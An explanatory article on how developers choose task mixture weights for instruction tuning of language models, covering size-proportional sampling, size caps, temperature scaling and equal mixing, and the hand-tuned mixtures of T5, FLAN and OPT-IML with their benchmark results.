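# How task mixture weights are set in instruction tuning of language models

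## What are task mixture weights, and why does someone have to choose them?

Instruction tuning further trains a pretrained language model on prompts paired with desired responses, drawn from many tasks. A task's mixture weight is its share of the training data. For example, translation might supply 20% of the examples, news summarization 10%, arithmetic 5%, and other tasks the rest. The training procedure doesn't determine these weights, so the people who train the model have to choose them.

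A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue a document fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Instruction tuning trains it further on next-token prediction, using prompts paired with desired responses. For example, the prompt "Please translate this sentence to French: The dog runs" might be paired with "Le chien court", and training makes that response more probable. This is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means training a pretrained model on examples of good output. It takes far less text than pretraining. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) describes FLAN, an early instruction-tuned model from Google. The underlying model was pretrained with a collection of 2.49 trillion tokens. Instruction tuning ran for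 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth as much.

Developers train a model on many tasks together mainly so that it can handle requests they didn't anticipate. FLAN trained on a mixture of 62 public datasets, and on kinds of task missing from its training it beat GPT-3, a larger model without instruction tuning, on 20 of 25 datasets. The usual explanation, repeated in *SMART* (Renduchintala, Bhatia and Ramakrishnan, 2024), is that training on several tasks at once favours internal representations that are useful to all of them. Training on one task alone can also make a model worse at others. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) tuned models on one of four business tasks at a time, and average scores on the other three fell below those of the untuned model every time. An emerging alternative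 to joint training, described in the RLHF Book's *Q&A 3*, is to train specialist models in parallel and then consolidate them into one.

### Weights, budget and repetition

A task, in this literature, is one kind of problem with its own set of examples. Suppose there are k tasks and task i has nᵢ examples. The mixture is then a list of weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative, that sum to 1. The budget B is the total number of examples the model trains on, counting repeats. Task i supplies wᵢ × B of them. Since only nᵢ different examples exist, training passes over the task's data

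wᵢ × B / nᵢ

times. One number therefore sets both how prominent a task is and how often its examples come round again. Doubling the weight of a small task produces no new examples, only more repeats of the old ones, and at a fixed budget the extra room has to come from other tasks.

The table covers three tasks of very different sizes, with a total budget of 100,000 examples. Each cell gives the weight, followed by the number of passes.

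| Task | Examples available | Pooled data | Equal weights | Weights set by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 160,000 | 0.80, 0.5 passes | 0.33, 0.2 passes | 0.60, 0.4 passes |
| News summaries | 38,000 | 0.19, 0.5 passes | 0.33, 0.9 passes | 0.30, 0.8 passes |
| Logic puzzles | 2,000 | 0.01, 0.5 passes | 0.33, 16.7 passes | 0.10, 5 passes |

Pooling the data gives the model 1,000 logic puzzles among 99,000 other examples, which may be too few to learn from. Under equal weights, the model sees each puzzle almost 17 times, while four-fifths of the translation data is unused. The hand-set column is a compromise between the two, but we can't tell from the arithmetic alone whether it is better.

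Renduchintala and colleagues, following earlier work on multitask training, say that a weighting should give the model enough data from a task to do it well, but not so much that it memorises the training set. That upper limit is hard to find.

O'Neill and colleagues trained on 5,000 examples of each business task for up to eight passes. The model's loss on unseen examples, which measures how badly it predicts the reference responses, reached its lowest point by about two passes and then rose, but the graded quality of its answers held steady or improved through all eight. General instruction-following got worse with the extra passes. In one case, the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, fell from 0.73 after two passes to 0.34 after eight.

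The limit on repetition seems to be much higher for long worked solutions to reasoning problems. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fixed training at 51,200 updates and varied only the number of distinct examples. With a 7-billion-parameter model, 128 passes over 400 examples beat a single pass over 51,200 by 12 to 26 percentage points on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. At least part of that gain comes from the model learning to finish its answers, since an unfinished answer scores nothing. The model finished only 24% of its answers after one pass, compared with about 89% after 32 passes. The benefit levelled off once the model could predict nearly every token of its training responses, and a smaller 4-billion-parameter model got worse, with average accuracy falling from 29% at eight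 passes to 12% at 128. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports up to 64 repetitions before overfitting.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Both O'Neill and colleagues and Kopiczko and colleagues found that answers can improve even as loss on unseen examples rises, so whether extra passes seem harmful depends largely on which measure a team uses. They disagree about side effects, since Kopiczko and colleagues saw no more forgetting from many passes over a small set than from one pass over a large one. There is no general number of passes above which a weight is too high.

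### Tasks, sources and domains

Developers can assign weights to groups of tasks as well as to single tasks. Flan 2022, a public collection used in much of the research on mixtures, has 1,840 tasks and about 17.6 million prompt-response pairs. They are grouped into five sources, which are collections that developers weight as one block. Weighting Flan 2022 by source therefore requires choosing five numbers instead of the 1,840 needed to weight it by task.

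People can reason about five numbers and try a few variations, but another rule then has to divide each source's weight among its tasks. If a source has a weight of 0.3 and its 150 tasks split that equally, each gets 0.002, whether it covers a rare skill or is the tenth version of a common task. Renduchintala and colleagues object to this kind of equal weighting. A large collection may contain many tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another, and a few representative ones might be enough. They set weights task by task, for budgets between 25,000 and 200,000 examples. With a budget of 25,000, an equal split would give each of the 1,840 tasks fewer than 14 examples.

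Some recent work uses even broader blocks. *DomainPilot* (2026) starts from hand-tuned ratios over eight domains, including chat, mathematics, safety and software engineering. *K2-V2* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented language model, reports its mixture in seven categories.

### Examples or tokens

A weight of 0.5 can mean half of the examples or half of the tokens, and the difference is large when tasks have answers of different lengths. Suppose a chat answer runs to 200 tokens and a mathematics answer to 2,000. A mixture with equal numbers of each is half mathematics by examples. By tokens it is 91% mathematics, because every pair of examples contains 2,200 answer tokens and 2,000 of them are mathematical. To split the tokens equally, a developer would have to include ten chat examples for each mathematics example, and mathematics would then make up only 9% of the examples.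 In general, if Lᵢ is the average length of an example in task i, its share of the tokens is

wᵢLᵢ / (w₁L₁ + … + wₖLₖ).

A tenfold difference in length is modest by current standards. *TrajLong* (2026) describes fine-tuning data that include 207,865 chat conversations totaling 0.247 billion tokens and 5,115 records of software-engineering work totaling 0.309 billion. The average software-engineering record is therefore about 50 times as long as the average conversation. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), Cantonese instructions, tasks and dialogues make up 49% of the rows but 29% of the tokens. Written-out reasoning widens such gaps. It accounts for 52% of all tokens in that mixture and is most concentrated in the coding and multilingual data that the developers added to protect general ability.

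Which count is the better guide depends on how the training code averages the model's errors. If it averages over all the response tokens in a batch, a long example influences the model roughly in proportion to its length. If it averages within each example first, a one-line answer counts as much as a ten-page one. *K2-V2* defines its weights by loss tokens, the tokens that enter the training objective, which usually exclude the prompt. *TrajLong* applies its weights to packed sequences, which join several records up to a length of 131,072 tokens. Packing brings the two counts much closer together, so software engineering accounts for 12.5% of the draws and 10.1% of the tokens.

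Papers do not always make clear whether mixture weights apply to examples or tokens. *ADAPT* (Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh, 2025) compares its method with equal mixing, which it describes both as sampling tasks uniformly and as giving each task about the same number of tokens. In its data, summarisation examples average 734 tokens and commonsense classification examples average 17, so the two descriptions define very different mixtures unless the sampler corrects for length.

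The repetition formula works in either unit, as long as B and nᵢ use the same one. Hugging Face fine-tuned *SmolLM3* (2025) on 1.8 billion tokens from 22 datasets, 1 billion without reasoning traces and 0.8 billion with them, and went through the whole set four times. The developers had already set the weights by deciding how much of each kind of data to include.

### Why no weighting is neutral

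Pooling all the data and drawing examples at random is still a choice of weights, since it weights each task in proportion to the size of its dataset. Size mostly reflects how easy the examples were to collect or generate, so one task can get a hundred times the weight of another without being a hundred times as useful.

A developer who wants equal weights must still choose what to make equal. Kadasi and colleagues use data from Natural Instructions, a public collection. Their data cover 1,229 tasks of 20 types, with about 4 million examples in total, and 394 of the tasks are translation. If a developer pools everything, translation supplies 30% of the examples but only 16% of the tokens. Weighting all 1,229 tasks equally would give it 32% of the examples, and weighting the 20 types equally would give it 5%. Translation's share therefore varies more than sixfold between these seemingly impartial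 rules, depending on how finely the people who assembled the collection divided it.

A fixed training budget also prevents any mixture from being neutral, because every example of one task takes the place of an example of another. Unlimited training would let developers give each task as much exposure as it needed, but the shares could still matter because tasks can interfere with one another. Developers who leave the weights at a default accept someone's earlier decisions about what data to collect and how to label it.

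### How researchers judge a mixture

Researchers compare sets of weights by testing the trained models on a group of tasks, and which set comes out better can depend on the tasks they choose. Held-in tasks were part of the training mixture but are tested with examples kept out of training, while held-out tasks were not in the mixture at all. Giving a task more weight often improves its held-in score until its examples are repeated too much, so a high held-in score may show little more than that the model was trained on that task. Held-out scores are closer to what most developers of general assistants want to know.

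Definitions of a held-out task vary in strictness. Wei and colleagues sorted their 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and counted a dataset as unseen only if the mixture contained nothing from its cluster. To test on logical inference between sentences, they removed every inference dataset and the paraphrase datasets as well. They had to train a separate model for each cluster they tested. A looser definition, common in other work, requires only that the particular dataset be absent from the mixture.

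The two most common benchmarks in published comparisons are MMLU and BBH. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects across the sciences, the humanities, the social sciences and professional fields such as medicine. BBH is a set of 23 hard tasks from a larger benchmark called BIG-Bench, some about language and some algorithmic, such as two-digit arithmetic. Mixture studies usually treat both as held out. Under the strict definition, MMLU would probably not count as held out for a model trained on Flan 2022, because that collection includes the FLAN datasets, some of which also contain exam-style questions. Researchers also have to choose how to combine the two scores. Renduchintala and colleagues average over all 80 subjects and tasks, so MMLU counts for 71% of the combined score.

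MMLU (2020) and BBH (2022) are dated as measures of leading models, and newer studies have replaced one or both. Kadasi and colleagues keep BBH but use MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, while *TrajLong* evaluates its models on long documents and on agent tasks such as searching the web and repairing software. Most of the published evidence on mixture weights still comes from MMLU and BBH. Those experiments used small models, for which the tests were hard. After instruction tuning on 25,000 examples, a 7-billion-parameter model in the study by Renduchintala and colleagues answered only about 40% of the MMLU questions correctly, which left plenty of room for a better mixture to raise the score.

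## What do the standard rules of thumb do, and where do they fail?

Computing mixture weights from dataset sizes takes the least compute because it requires no trial runs. Of the four rules that do this, size-proportional sampling and equal mixing are opposite extremes, and developers use a size cap or temperature scaling to get weights in between.

### Four formulas

Size-proportional sampling, which is what pooling the data amounts to, gives task i the weight

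wᵢ = nᵢ / N,

where nᵢ is the number of examples in its dataset and N is the total across all datasets. Putting this weight into the repetition formula, wᵢ × B / nᵢ, gives B / N passes for every task. The trouble comes when one dataset is far larger than the rest and fills most of every batch.

A size cap limits how many of a dataset's examples count towards its weight. With a cap of K,

wᵢ = min(nᵢ, K) / Σⱼ min(nⱼ, K),

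where Σⱼ means adding up over all the tasks. Datasets smaller than K keep their proportions to one another, and all datasets larger than K get the same weight. The cap does not remove any examples. The model can still draw from the whole of a large dataset, but it does so less often.

Temperature scaling narrows the differences between all the datasets, large and small. It raises each size to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

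wᵢ = nᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ nⱼ^(1/T).

If one dataset is 100 times as large as another, it gets 100^(1/T) times the weight, which is 100 times at T = 1, 10 times at T = 2 and about 3 times at T = 4.

Equal mixing gives each of k tasks a weight of 1/k. The model therefore makes B / (k × nᵢ) passes over dataset i, so it repeats a dataset 100 times as often as one 100 times larger.

Adjusting either the cap or the temperature moves the weights between size-proportional and equal. The weights are size-proportional when the cap is above the size of the largest dataset, and equal when it is at or below the size of the smallest. With temperature, they are size-proportional at T = 1 and approach equality as T grows.

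The table applies the rules to datasets of 1,000,000, 100,000 and 10,000 examples, with a budget of 300,000. Each cell gives the weight, followed by the number of passes.

| Rule | 1,000,000 examples | 100,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size-proportional | 90%, 0.27 passes | 9%, 0.27 passes | 1%, 0.27 passes |
| Size cap, K = 100,000 | 48%, 0.14 passes | 48%, 1.4 passes | 5%, 1.4 passes |
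| Temperature, T = 2, no cap | 71%, 0.21 passes | 22%, 0.67 passes | 7%, 2.1 passes |
| Equal | 33%, 0.1 passes | 33%, 1 pass | 33%, 10 passes |

Size-proportional sampling draws only about 2,700 of the 10,000 examples in the smallest dataset, whereas equal mixing draws each of them ten times and leaves 90% of the largest dataset unused.

Of the two intermediate rules, the cap takes weight only from the largest dataset, so the ratio between the other two stays at ten to one. The temperature narrows that ratio to about three to one, but the largest dataset keeps 71% of the mixture. A cap therefore suits a collection with one or two giant datasets, while a temperature suits one with a wide spread of sizes. Developers can also combine the rules, and capping at 100,000 before applying T = 2 gives 43%, 43% and 14%.

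Neither K nor T has a recommended value, and the effect of a given K depends on the sizes of the datasets in the collection. In this example, a cap of 3,000 produces equal mixing, while a cap of 300,000 leaves the largest dataset with 73% of the mixture.

### The T5 comparison

The best-known test of these rules predates instruction tuning. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, introduced T5, a Google model that handles every task by taking in text and producing text. They trained a 220-million-parameter version on a mixture of text classification, question answering, news summarisation, and translation from English into German, French and Romanian. The mixture also included a very large set of unlabelled web text, on which the model learned to fill in missing passages. They borrowed temperature scaling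 from multilingual BERT, an earlier model whose developers had used it to give rarer languages enough training.

Training ran for 786,432 steps on every mixture. The table gives most of the results. GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of classification tasks, SQuAD tests reading comprehension, and the translation scores measure overlap with reference translations. For comparison, the last row shows results for the model when it trained first on unlabelled text and then on each task separately.

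| Rule | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD | To German | To French | To Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 76.13 | 63.37 | 76.51 | 23.89 | 34.31 | 26.78 |
| K = 65,536 | 80.45 | 69.95 | 77.25 | 24.35 | 34.99 | 27.10 |
| K = 262,144 | 81.67 | 67.94 | 78.17 | 24.57 | 35.19 | 27.39 |
| K = 524,288 | 81.42 | 67.30 | 79.78 | 25.21 | 36.30 | 27.76 |
| K = 1,048,576 | 80.80 | 67.38 | 80.36 | 25.66 | 36.93 | 27.68 |
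| K = 2,097,152 | 79.83 | 65.10 | 79.50 | 25.82 | 37.22 | 27.13 |
| T = 2 | 81.90 | 69.92 | 79.42 | 25.42 | 36.72 | 27.20 |
| T = 8 | 77.21 | 66.07 | 77.14 | 24.55 | 35.35 | 27.17 |
| Separate training | 83.28 | 71.36 | 80.88 | 26.98 | 39.82 | 27.65 |

Equal mixing did worst on all six of these measures. On GLUE it scored 76.13, compared with 81.90 for T = 2. Raffel and colleagues had expected it to do badly and included it mainly to show how much a poor choice of weights could hurt performance.

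No single cap was best for every task in Raffel and colleagues' experiments. SuperGLUE did best with the smallest cap tried, and SQuAD with one sixteen times as large. The paper describes a "sweet spot" for most tasks, with French translation as the exception because its score rose with every increase in the cap, but German scores rose steadily too. A bigger cap gave these large translation datasets more of the training budget, and SuperGLUE's score fell by almost five points between the smallest cap and the largest.

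T = 2 was a reasonable compromise for a developer who had to pick one setting for all the tasks. It beat the best cap on only two of the seven measures (GLUE and summarisation, where all the scores were close together), but it came near the best cap on most of the others.

We can learn only a limited amount about instruction tuning from this experiment. Raffel and colleagues could choose a different saved checkpoint for each task, so the scores in one row of the table may come from different checkpoints. A developer of a general assistant has to release a single model for all tasks.

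The second and more serious limitation comes from the unlabelled text. This model learned language from the mixture, so the weights also determined how much general language training it got. Suppose we add 100 million unlabelled passages to the three datasets in the earlier example. Size-proportional sampling would give the passages 99% of the mixture. A cap of 100,000 would reduce their share to 32%, and a cap of 1,000,000 would reduce it to 47%. Changing the cap K therefore changes both the balance between the tasks and the amount of unlabelled text.

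Raffel and colleagues list too little unlabelled text as a possible reason equal mixing fails, along with overfitting on small datasets and undertraining on large ones. In a related experiment that supports this idea, they trained a model on a mixture of tasks and then tuned it further on each task. Leaving unlabelled text out of the first stage lowered the final SuperGLUE score from 71.03 to 65.36. Instruction tuning starts from a pretrained model, so this part of the harm from equal mixing should mostly disappear.

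### How the cap passed into instruction tuning

Wei and colleagues adopted the size cap for FLAN in 2021. They kept at most 30,000 examples from each dataset and set K at 3,000. The 30,000 limit didn't affect the weights, because any dataset that reached it was already well above K. A dataset with 3,000 examples got the same share as one with 30,000, so the model saw each example in the smaller one ten times as often. Only datasets with fewer than 3,000 examples got a smaller share, so the mixture was probably close to equal.

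In the same year, *ExT5* (Aribandi, Tay and colleagues, 2021) used a cap a hundred times as high, at 300,000 examples per task. Its 107 tasks had 18 million examples, an average of about 168,000 each, and the cap limited only the larger ones. ExT5 mixed these tasks into pretraining, so it was not instruction-tuned in the sense used here. But it controlled the amount of unlabelled text with a separate ratio, using two unlabelled examples for each labelled one in the base-sized models and four in the larger ones. This separated the effect of the balance between tasks from the effect of the amount of ordinary text, which the T5 experiment had confused.

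In 2022, researchers at Meta ran the most direct test of the cap in instruction tuning. They tuned a 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, the company's openly released language model, on more than a thousand tasks. They tried nine caps between 128 and 1,000,000, the highest of which was effectively no cap, and trained for 4,000 steps with each. They then tested the models on tasks from the training mixture, new tasks from categories in the mixture, and tasks from categories that the mixture left out.

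Every model with a cap had a higher average score than the one without. In zero-shot tests, where the prompt contains no worked examples, the model with a cap of 4,096 scored 17.2 on word analogies, compared with 8.8 without a cap, and 41.5 on MMLU, compared with 39.2. Below about 4,096, the choice of cap made little difference. The researchers picked 4,096 because it had the highest average, but 128 came close.

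Those two caps give very different weights. A cap of 4,096 affected about half of the datasets, while a cap of 512 affected 97% of them and made the mixture almost equal. So a nearly equal mixture did about as well as one that still took some account of dataset size.

The individual scores also seem noisy. On detecting stereotypes, the zero-shot score was 59.1 with a cap of 128, 47.9 with 1,024, 58.9 with 4,096 and 48.2 with 8,192. Nothing about the weights would explain ten-point swings in alternating directions. The sweep is good evidence for using a cap, but not for choosing any particular value. It also doesn't show how much weight each collection of tasks should get, which the same researchers tested separately.

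### When equal mixing does harm

Two studies from 2025 compare size-proportional sampling with equal mixing on newer models, and their results seem at first to conflict. *DynamixSFT* (Shin, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used Tülu 2 and Tülu 3, two public collections of instruction data. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, size-proportional sampling on Tülu 2 averaged 50.00 over ten benchmarks, against 46.68 for equal mixing. On Tülu 3 the averages were 61.55 and 56.72. Equal mixing did worse on every benchmark with both collections. The largest loss was on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows explicit instructions. The IFEval score on Tülu 3 was 72.80 with size-proportional sampling and 60.46 with equal mixing.

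Kadasi and colleagues found almost no difference between size-proportional sampling and equal mixing. At their largest budget, Qwen3-0.6B averaged 21.66 over eleven benchmarks with size-proportional sampling and 21.54 with equal mixing. The small size of their models probably doesn't explain this result, because Shin and colleagues found gaps of about two to three points with a 1-billion-parameter model.

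Repetition is a better candidate explanation. Kadasi and colleagues trained on at most 10% of their data, or about 46 million tokens. An equal split among 20 task types gives each one 2.3 million tokens. Even the smallest type has about 2.2 million, so equal mixing repeated almost no data.

Shin and colleagues trained for the equivalent of two passes over each collection. Tülu 2 has about 320,000 examples in 16 datasets, so two passes would use about 640,000 examples, and equal mixing would draw about 40,000 from each dataset. Each example in a dataset of 1,000 would be used about 40 times, while some examples in the largest datasets would not be used at all. Shin and colleagues attribute the poor scores to this over- and under-sampling.

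If that is right, a developer can roughly predict when equal mixing will be harmful by calculating how many passes it makes over each dataset. Equal mixing is fairly safe while the training budget is small enough that no dataset has to be repeated. As the budget grows, the smallest datasets are the first to repeat.

The Tülu result also somewhat overstates how well size-proportional sampling works. People had already chosen by hand which datasets to include in these collections and how much of each to use. Shin and colleagues assume that the resulting sizes partly reflect what each dataset is meant to contribute. Size-proportional sampling preserves those choices about size, which equal mixing discards. It might do much worse on an uncurated collection.

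### What dataset size leaves out

All four formulas use only the number of examples in each dataset. They therefore give the same weights regardless of the model's size, its intended use (such as coding or translation), or how many examples it will be trained on.

The missing budget is the easiest problem to fix. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, discusses UniMax, a rule that divides the budget as equally as possible but limits the number of passes over each dataset. Once a dataset reaches the limit, the rest of its share goes to the others. With a limit of four passes, the smallest dataset in the example above would supply 40,000 of the 300,000 examples (13%) and the other two 130,000 each (43%). Someone still has to choose the limit, and according to the survey, a bad choice can hurt performance on the larger datasets.

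Difficulty is harder to deal with. Raffel and colleagues define it as how much data a model must see before it can do a task well, and they say the right proportions depend partly on it. A dataset's size mostly reflects how easy its examples were to produce, so size-proportional sampling may devote most of training to the task that needs it least.

A small experiment by Shin and colleagues shows that training sets of the same size can have different effects on a model. They divided each dataset in Tülu 2 into three equal parts, according to how well another language model could predict the text. They then combined the corresponding thirds into three training sets with the same size and mixture weights, so none of the four rules would distinguish between them. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the least predictable third averaged 29.58 on knowledge and reasoning and 19.97 on coding and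 mathematics. The same model trained on the most predictable third averaged 28.47 on knowledge and reasoning and 22.26 on coding and mathematics.

The rules also don't account for redundancy between tasks. Suppose someone splits the million-example dataset into ten datasets of 100,000. The combined share of this material rises from 33% to 83% under equal mixing, from 48% to 90% with a cap of 100,000, and from 71% to 88% at T = 2. The split completely cancels the effect of the cap. Ten overlapping datasets from different authors would have much the same effect.

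Size-proportional sampling is the only rule unaffected by such relabelling, but it has a similar weakness. If a developer generates nine paraphrases of every example in the smallest dataset, that dataset's weight rises from 1% to 8%, even though the paraphrases may teach the model very little that is new. *Learning Task Mixtures from Task Affinities* (2025) criticizes rules of this kind for letting large sources overwhelm the mixture and redundant tasks waste the budget.

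Size-proportional sampling also doesn't account for data quality. Tülu 2 includes LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, cites LIMA as evidence that such a set can match more than 50,000 noisy examples. In a pool of 320,000 examples, size-proportional sampling gives LIMA a weight of about 0.3%. A developer could multiply each dataset's size by a quality score before computing the weights, but choosing the scores would again require human judgement.

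Finally, the formulas do not account for what the model can already do. A task the model largely learned in pretraining needs only a few examples, perhaps just enough to show the expected format. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning helped on only three of seven commonsense and coreference tasks that amounted to completing a sentence, and concluded that it adds little when a task closely resembles pretraining. Those tasks were not in the training mixture, so the result does not directly measure the value of training on them, but it suggests that the useful amount of data depends on the model as well as the dataset.

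### Which rules researchers still use

Size-proportional sampling and equal mixing remain the usual baselines. Shin et al. and Kadasi et al. both use them, and according to the 2026 survey, researchers still consider them strong baselines because they are simple and tend to work reliably in different settings.

Temperature scaling is also in current use. Roitman recommends it for balancing tasks and domains. *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (2026), which describes a model trained on images and text, weights the datasets within each category by the square root of their size, for a mixture of about 984,000 examples. This is the same as T = 2, but the paper gives the "temperature" as 0.5 because it uses the word for the exponent, 1/T. Entering 0.5 as T in the usual formula would instead square the sizes and give the largest of the three example datasets 99% of the mixture.

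Developers can also use one rule within groups of tasks and another between them. In one set of experiments, Aribandi and colleagues sampled in proportion to dataset size within each family of tasks but equally between families, so a large dataset could dominate its own family without reducing the other families' shares.

Neither Shin and colleagues nor Kadasi and colleagues compare their new method with a size cap or a temperature, even though T = 2 did much better than equal mixing in the T5 experiment and a cap beat no cap in Meta's. A method that beats both equal and size-proportional mixing might therefore still do no better than weighting each dataset by the square root of its size, which takes almost no computation.

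## How were the weights of the large multitask collections set by hand?

Formulas based on dataset size can divide a source's weight among its tasks, but someone still has to decide how much weight each source gets. Renduchintala and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no principled method existed for this, only "manual tuning" and practitioners' intuition. They were referring to the work of two teams. Researchers at Meta trained a model on ten mixtures and picked one. Researchers at Google removed one source at a time to see how much it contributed, then used their judgement to set the weights. Both teams published between December 2022 and January 2023, so their models are old, but their papers describe in unusual detail how they chose the weights.

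### How Meta chose among ten mixtures

The comparison of size caps described above comes from *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022). A cap on each dataset does not limit a source that contains many datasets. Under size-proportional sampling, 71% of OPT-IML's training examples would have come from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of 1,613 tasks. Another 18% would have come from PromptSource (P3), only 5% from Flan 2021, and the other 6% from CrossFit, ExMix, T5 and UnifiedSKG combined.

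Even these shares depended on how the team processed the data. As downloaded, PromptSource was slightly larger than Super-NaturalInstructions, with 12.8 million examples against 12.4 million. The team then filtered the tasks and took at most 100,000 examples from each. This limit favours Super-NaturalInstructions, which spreads its examples over nearly six times as many tasks, and probably explains part of the shift.

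Iyer and colleagues were concerned about format as well as content. Super-NaturalInstructions puts a formal definition of the task before each input, while Flan asks a short question and lists the possible answers. Because a model trained mostly on one source may become too used to its format, they gave each source a fixed weight and sampled the datasets within it by size.

The team compared the original proportions with nine alternatives, using the same 30-billion-parameter model and training length as in the test of caps. All nine reduced the share of Super-NaturalInstructions (to 25–40%) and increased the shares of Flan (to 20–35%) and PromptSource (to 25–45%). The team gave no rule for picking these values.

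They tested each model on the same three groups of tasks as before, with at most 250 examples per task. They ran most tests both with no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and with five (five-shot). Some tests measured accuracy, but most measured Rouge-L, the overlap in wording between the model's answer and a reference answer. They averaged the results by source because they wanted weights that worked well for as many sources as possible.

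The table shows six of the ten mixtures. The weights are percentages for CrossFit, ExMix, Flan, Super-NaturalInstructions, PromptSource, T5 and UnifiedSKG, in that order. The last column is the unweighted average of the 19 scores published for each mixture, and it may differ slightly from the average the team used.

| Weights | Held-out Flan, zero-shot | Reasoning, five-shot | New Super-NaturalInstructions tasks, zero-shot | MMLU, zero-shot / five-shot | Plain average |
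|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/1/5/71/18/1/2 (original) | 79.2 | 23.4 | 69.3 | 37.3 / 35.3 | 55.1 |
| 2/1/27/40/27/1/2 | 86.8 | 21.3 | 67.3 | 36.3 / 30.3 | 55.9 |
| 7/1/35/25/28/2/2 | 85.6 | 19.9 | 65.1 | 36.3 / 31.9 | 55.8 |
| 4/2/20/25/45/2/2 (chosen) | 88.8 | 13.1 | 63.0 | 38.2 / 33.2 | 55.5 |
| 3/3/25/25/35/7/2 | 91.2 | 18.4 | 59.7 | 37.5 / 33.7 | 55.4 |
| 0/0/35/30/35/0/0 | 86.0 | 15.3 | 60.8 | 36.6 / 28.6 | 54.2 |

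Iyer and colleagues named 4/2/20/25/45/2/2, 2/1/27/40/27/1/2 and 7/1/35/25/28/2/2 as the three best mixtures on average. They used the first for their final models without explaining why they preferred it to the other two. The same three have the highest plain averages, but the chosen mixture ranks last among them, 0.4 points behind the leader. So the trials reduced the options to three, and the final choice seems to have been a judgement.

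Under the original proportions, an average Flan task got roughly 1.6 times the weight of an average Super-NaturalInstructions task. The chosen weights raised this ratio to about 18.

### What the chosen weights gained and lost

The plain averages of all ten mixtures differ by at most 1.7 points, but some individual scores vary much more. The zero-shot score on held-out Flan ranged from 79.2 with the original proportions to 91.2 with 3/3/25/25/35/7/2. This score covers a single task, COPA, in which the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event. With 250 test examples, the 12-point difference is 30 questions.

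Increasing Flan's share helped only up to a point. The chosen mixture, with 20% Flan, scored 88.8 on COPA, while the six mixtures with 35% Flan scored between 81.2 and 88.0. Iyer and colleagues concluded that the sources complement one another, since a larger share of PromptSource and CrossFit seemed to help with Flan's held-out task.

The chosen mixture lost the most in reasoning, where its five-shot score was 13.1, the lowest of the ten, compared with 23.4 for the original proportions. The team measured reasoning with Rouge-L on two datasets, GSM8K (mathematics word problems) and StrategyQA (questions that take several steps to answer). The score therefore reflects how closely the model's explanation resembled the reference, so a correct answer with no explanation could score badly. Iyer and colleagues acknowledged that developers who want a model to write out its reasoning would do better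 with other weights.

On MMLU, the chosen weights had the best zero-shot score of the ten, but the original proportions had the best five-shot score and the best average of the two scores. Based on MMLU alone, there would have been little reason to move away from size-proportional sampling.

The team also concluded that a diverse set of sources helps, because the worst mixture was the one that dropped all four small sources. That is plausible, but that mixture's plain average was only 0.6 points below the next worst, and the scores look noisy. For example, the mixtures 2/1/35/25/34/1/2 and 2/1/35/25/30/5/2 differ only in that the second moves 4% of the total weight from PromptSource to T5. The five-shot score on new Super-NaturalInstructions tasks was 53.5 for the first and 62.4 for the second, although both gave Super-NaturalInstructions a weight of 25%.

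The paper also contains two sets of MMLU scores for the weights 2/1/27/40/27/1/2. They are 36.3 zero-shot and 30.3 five-shot in the comparison of mixtures, but 40.9 and 36.8 where the same weights serve as the baseline for a later experiment. An unreported difference in set-up may be responsible, but the zero-shot gap of 4.6 points is larger than the range across all ten mixtures (34.5 to 38.2). There is fairly good evidence that 71% was too much Super-NaturalInstructions for COPA, but very weak evidence that 4/2/20/25/45/2/2 is better than its closest rivals.

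### Reasoning, pretraining and dialogue data

Iyer and colleagues tested separately whether to add three other kinds of data. For reasoning, they collected 14 datasets whose answers include an explanation, and kept GSM8K and StrategyQA for testing. They started from the 2/1/27/40/27/1/2 percent mixture and moved 1%, 2% or 4% of the total from Super-NaturalInstructions to reasoning data.

| Share of reasoning data | Reasoning, zero-shot / five-shot | MMLU, zero-shot / five-shot | Toxicity detection, five-shot |
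|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 / 22.0 | 40.9 / 36.8 | 59.3 |
| 1% | 31.3 / 32.0 | 40.6 / 36.4 | 67.7 |
| 2% | 30.0 / 31.1 | 38.7 / 35.9 | 60.8 |
| 4% | 30.5 / 30.8 | 40.6 / 33.2 | 57.7 |

A share of 1% produced the entire gain in reasoning, and larger shares lowered some other scores, so the team chose 1%. They did not test smaller shares. The zero-shot score rose from 2.4 to 31.3, which suggests that the model mainly learned to write an explanation instead of a bare answer. That would also explain why so little data was enough. But the experiment did not use the final weights, so it does not show how much the extra 1% would make up for the drop in the reasoning score under the weights 4/2/20/25/45/2/2.

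The team had noticed that training was more stable when the mixture included some ordinary text, so they also tried adding text from OPT's pretraining data. Without it, the model averaged 46.0 zero-shot and 57.6 five-shot. With 5% it averaged 45.5 and 59.4, and with 50% it averaged 44.8 and 57.4. A share of 10% did almost as well as 5%. They chose 5% because the five-shot gain was larger than the zero-shot loss.

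The team tried making 0.5% of the mixture dialogue, taken from the training data of BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot. The zero-shot average fell from 46.0 to 44.8, mostly because stereotype detection fell from 58.9 to 51.9 and word analogies from 17.2 to 10.4. The five-shot average barely changed, and the team left dialogue data out.

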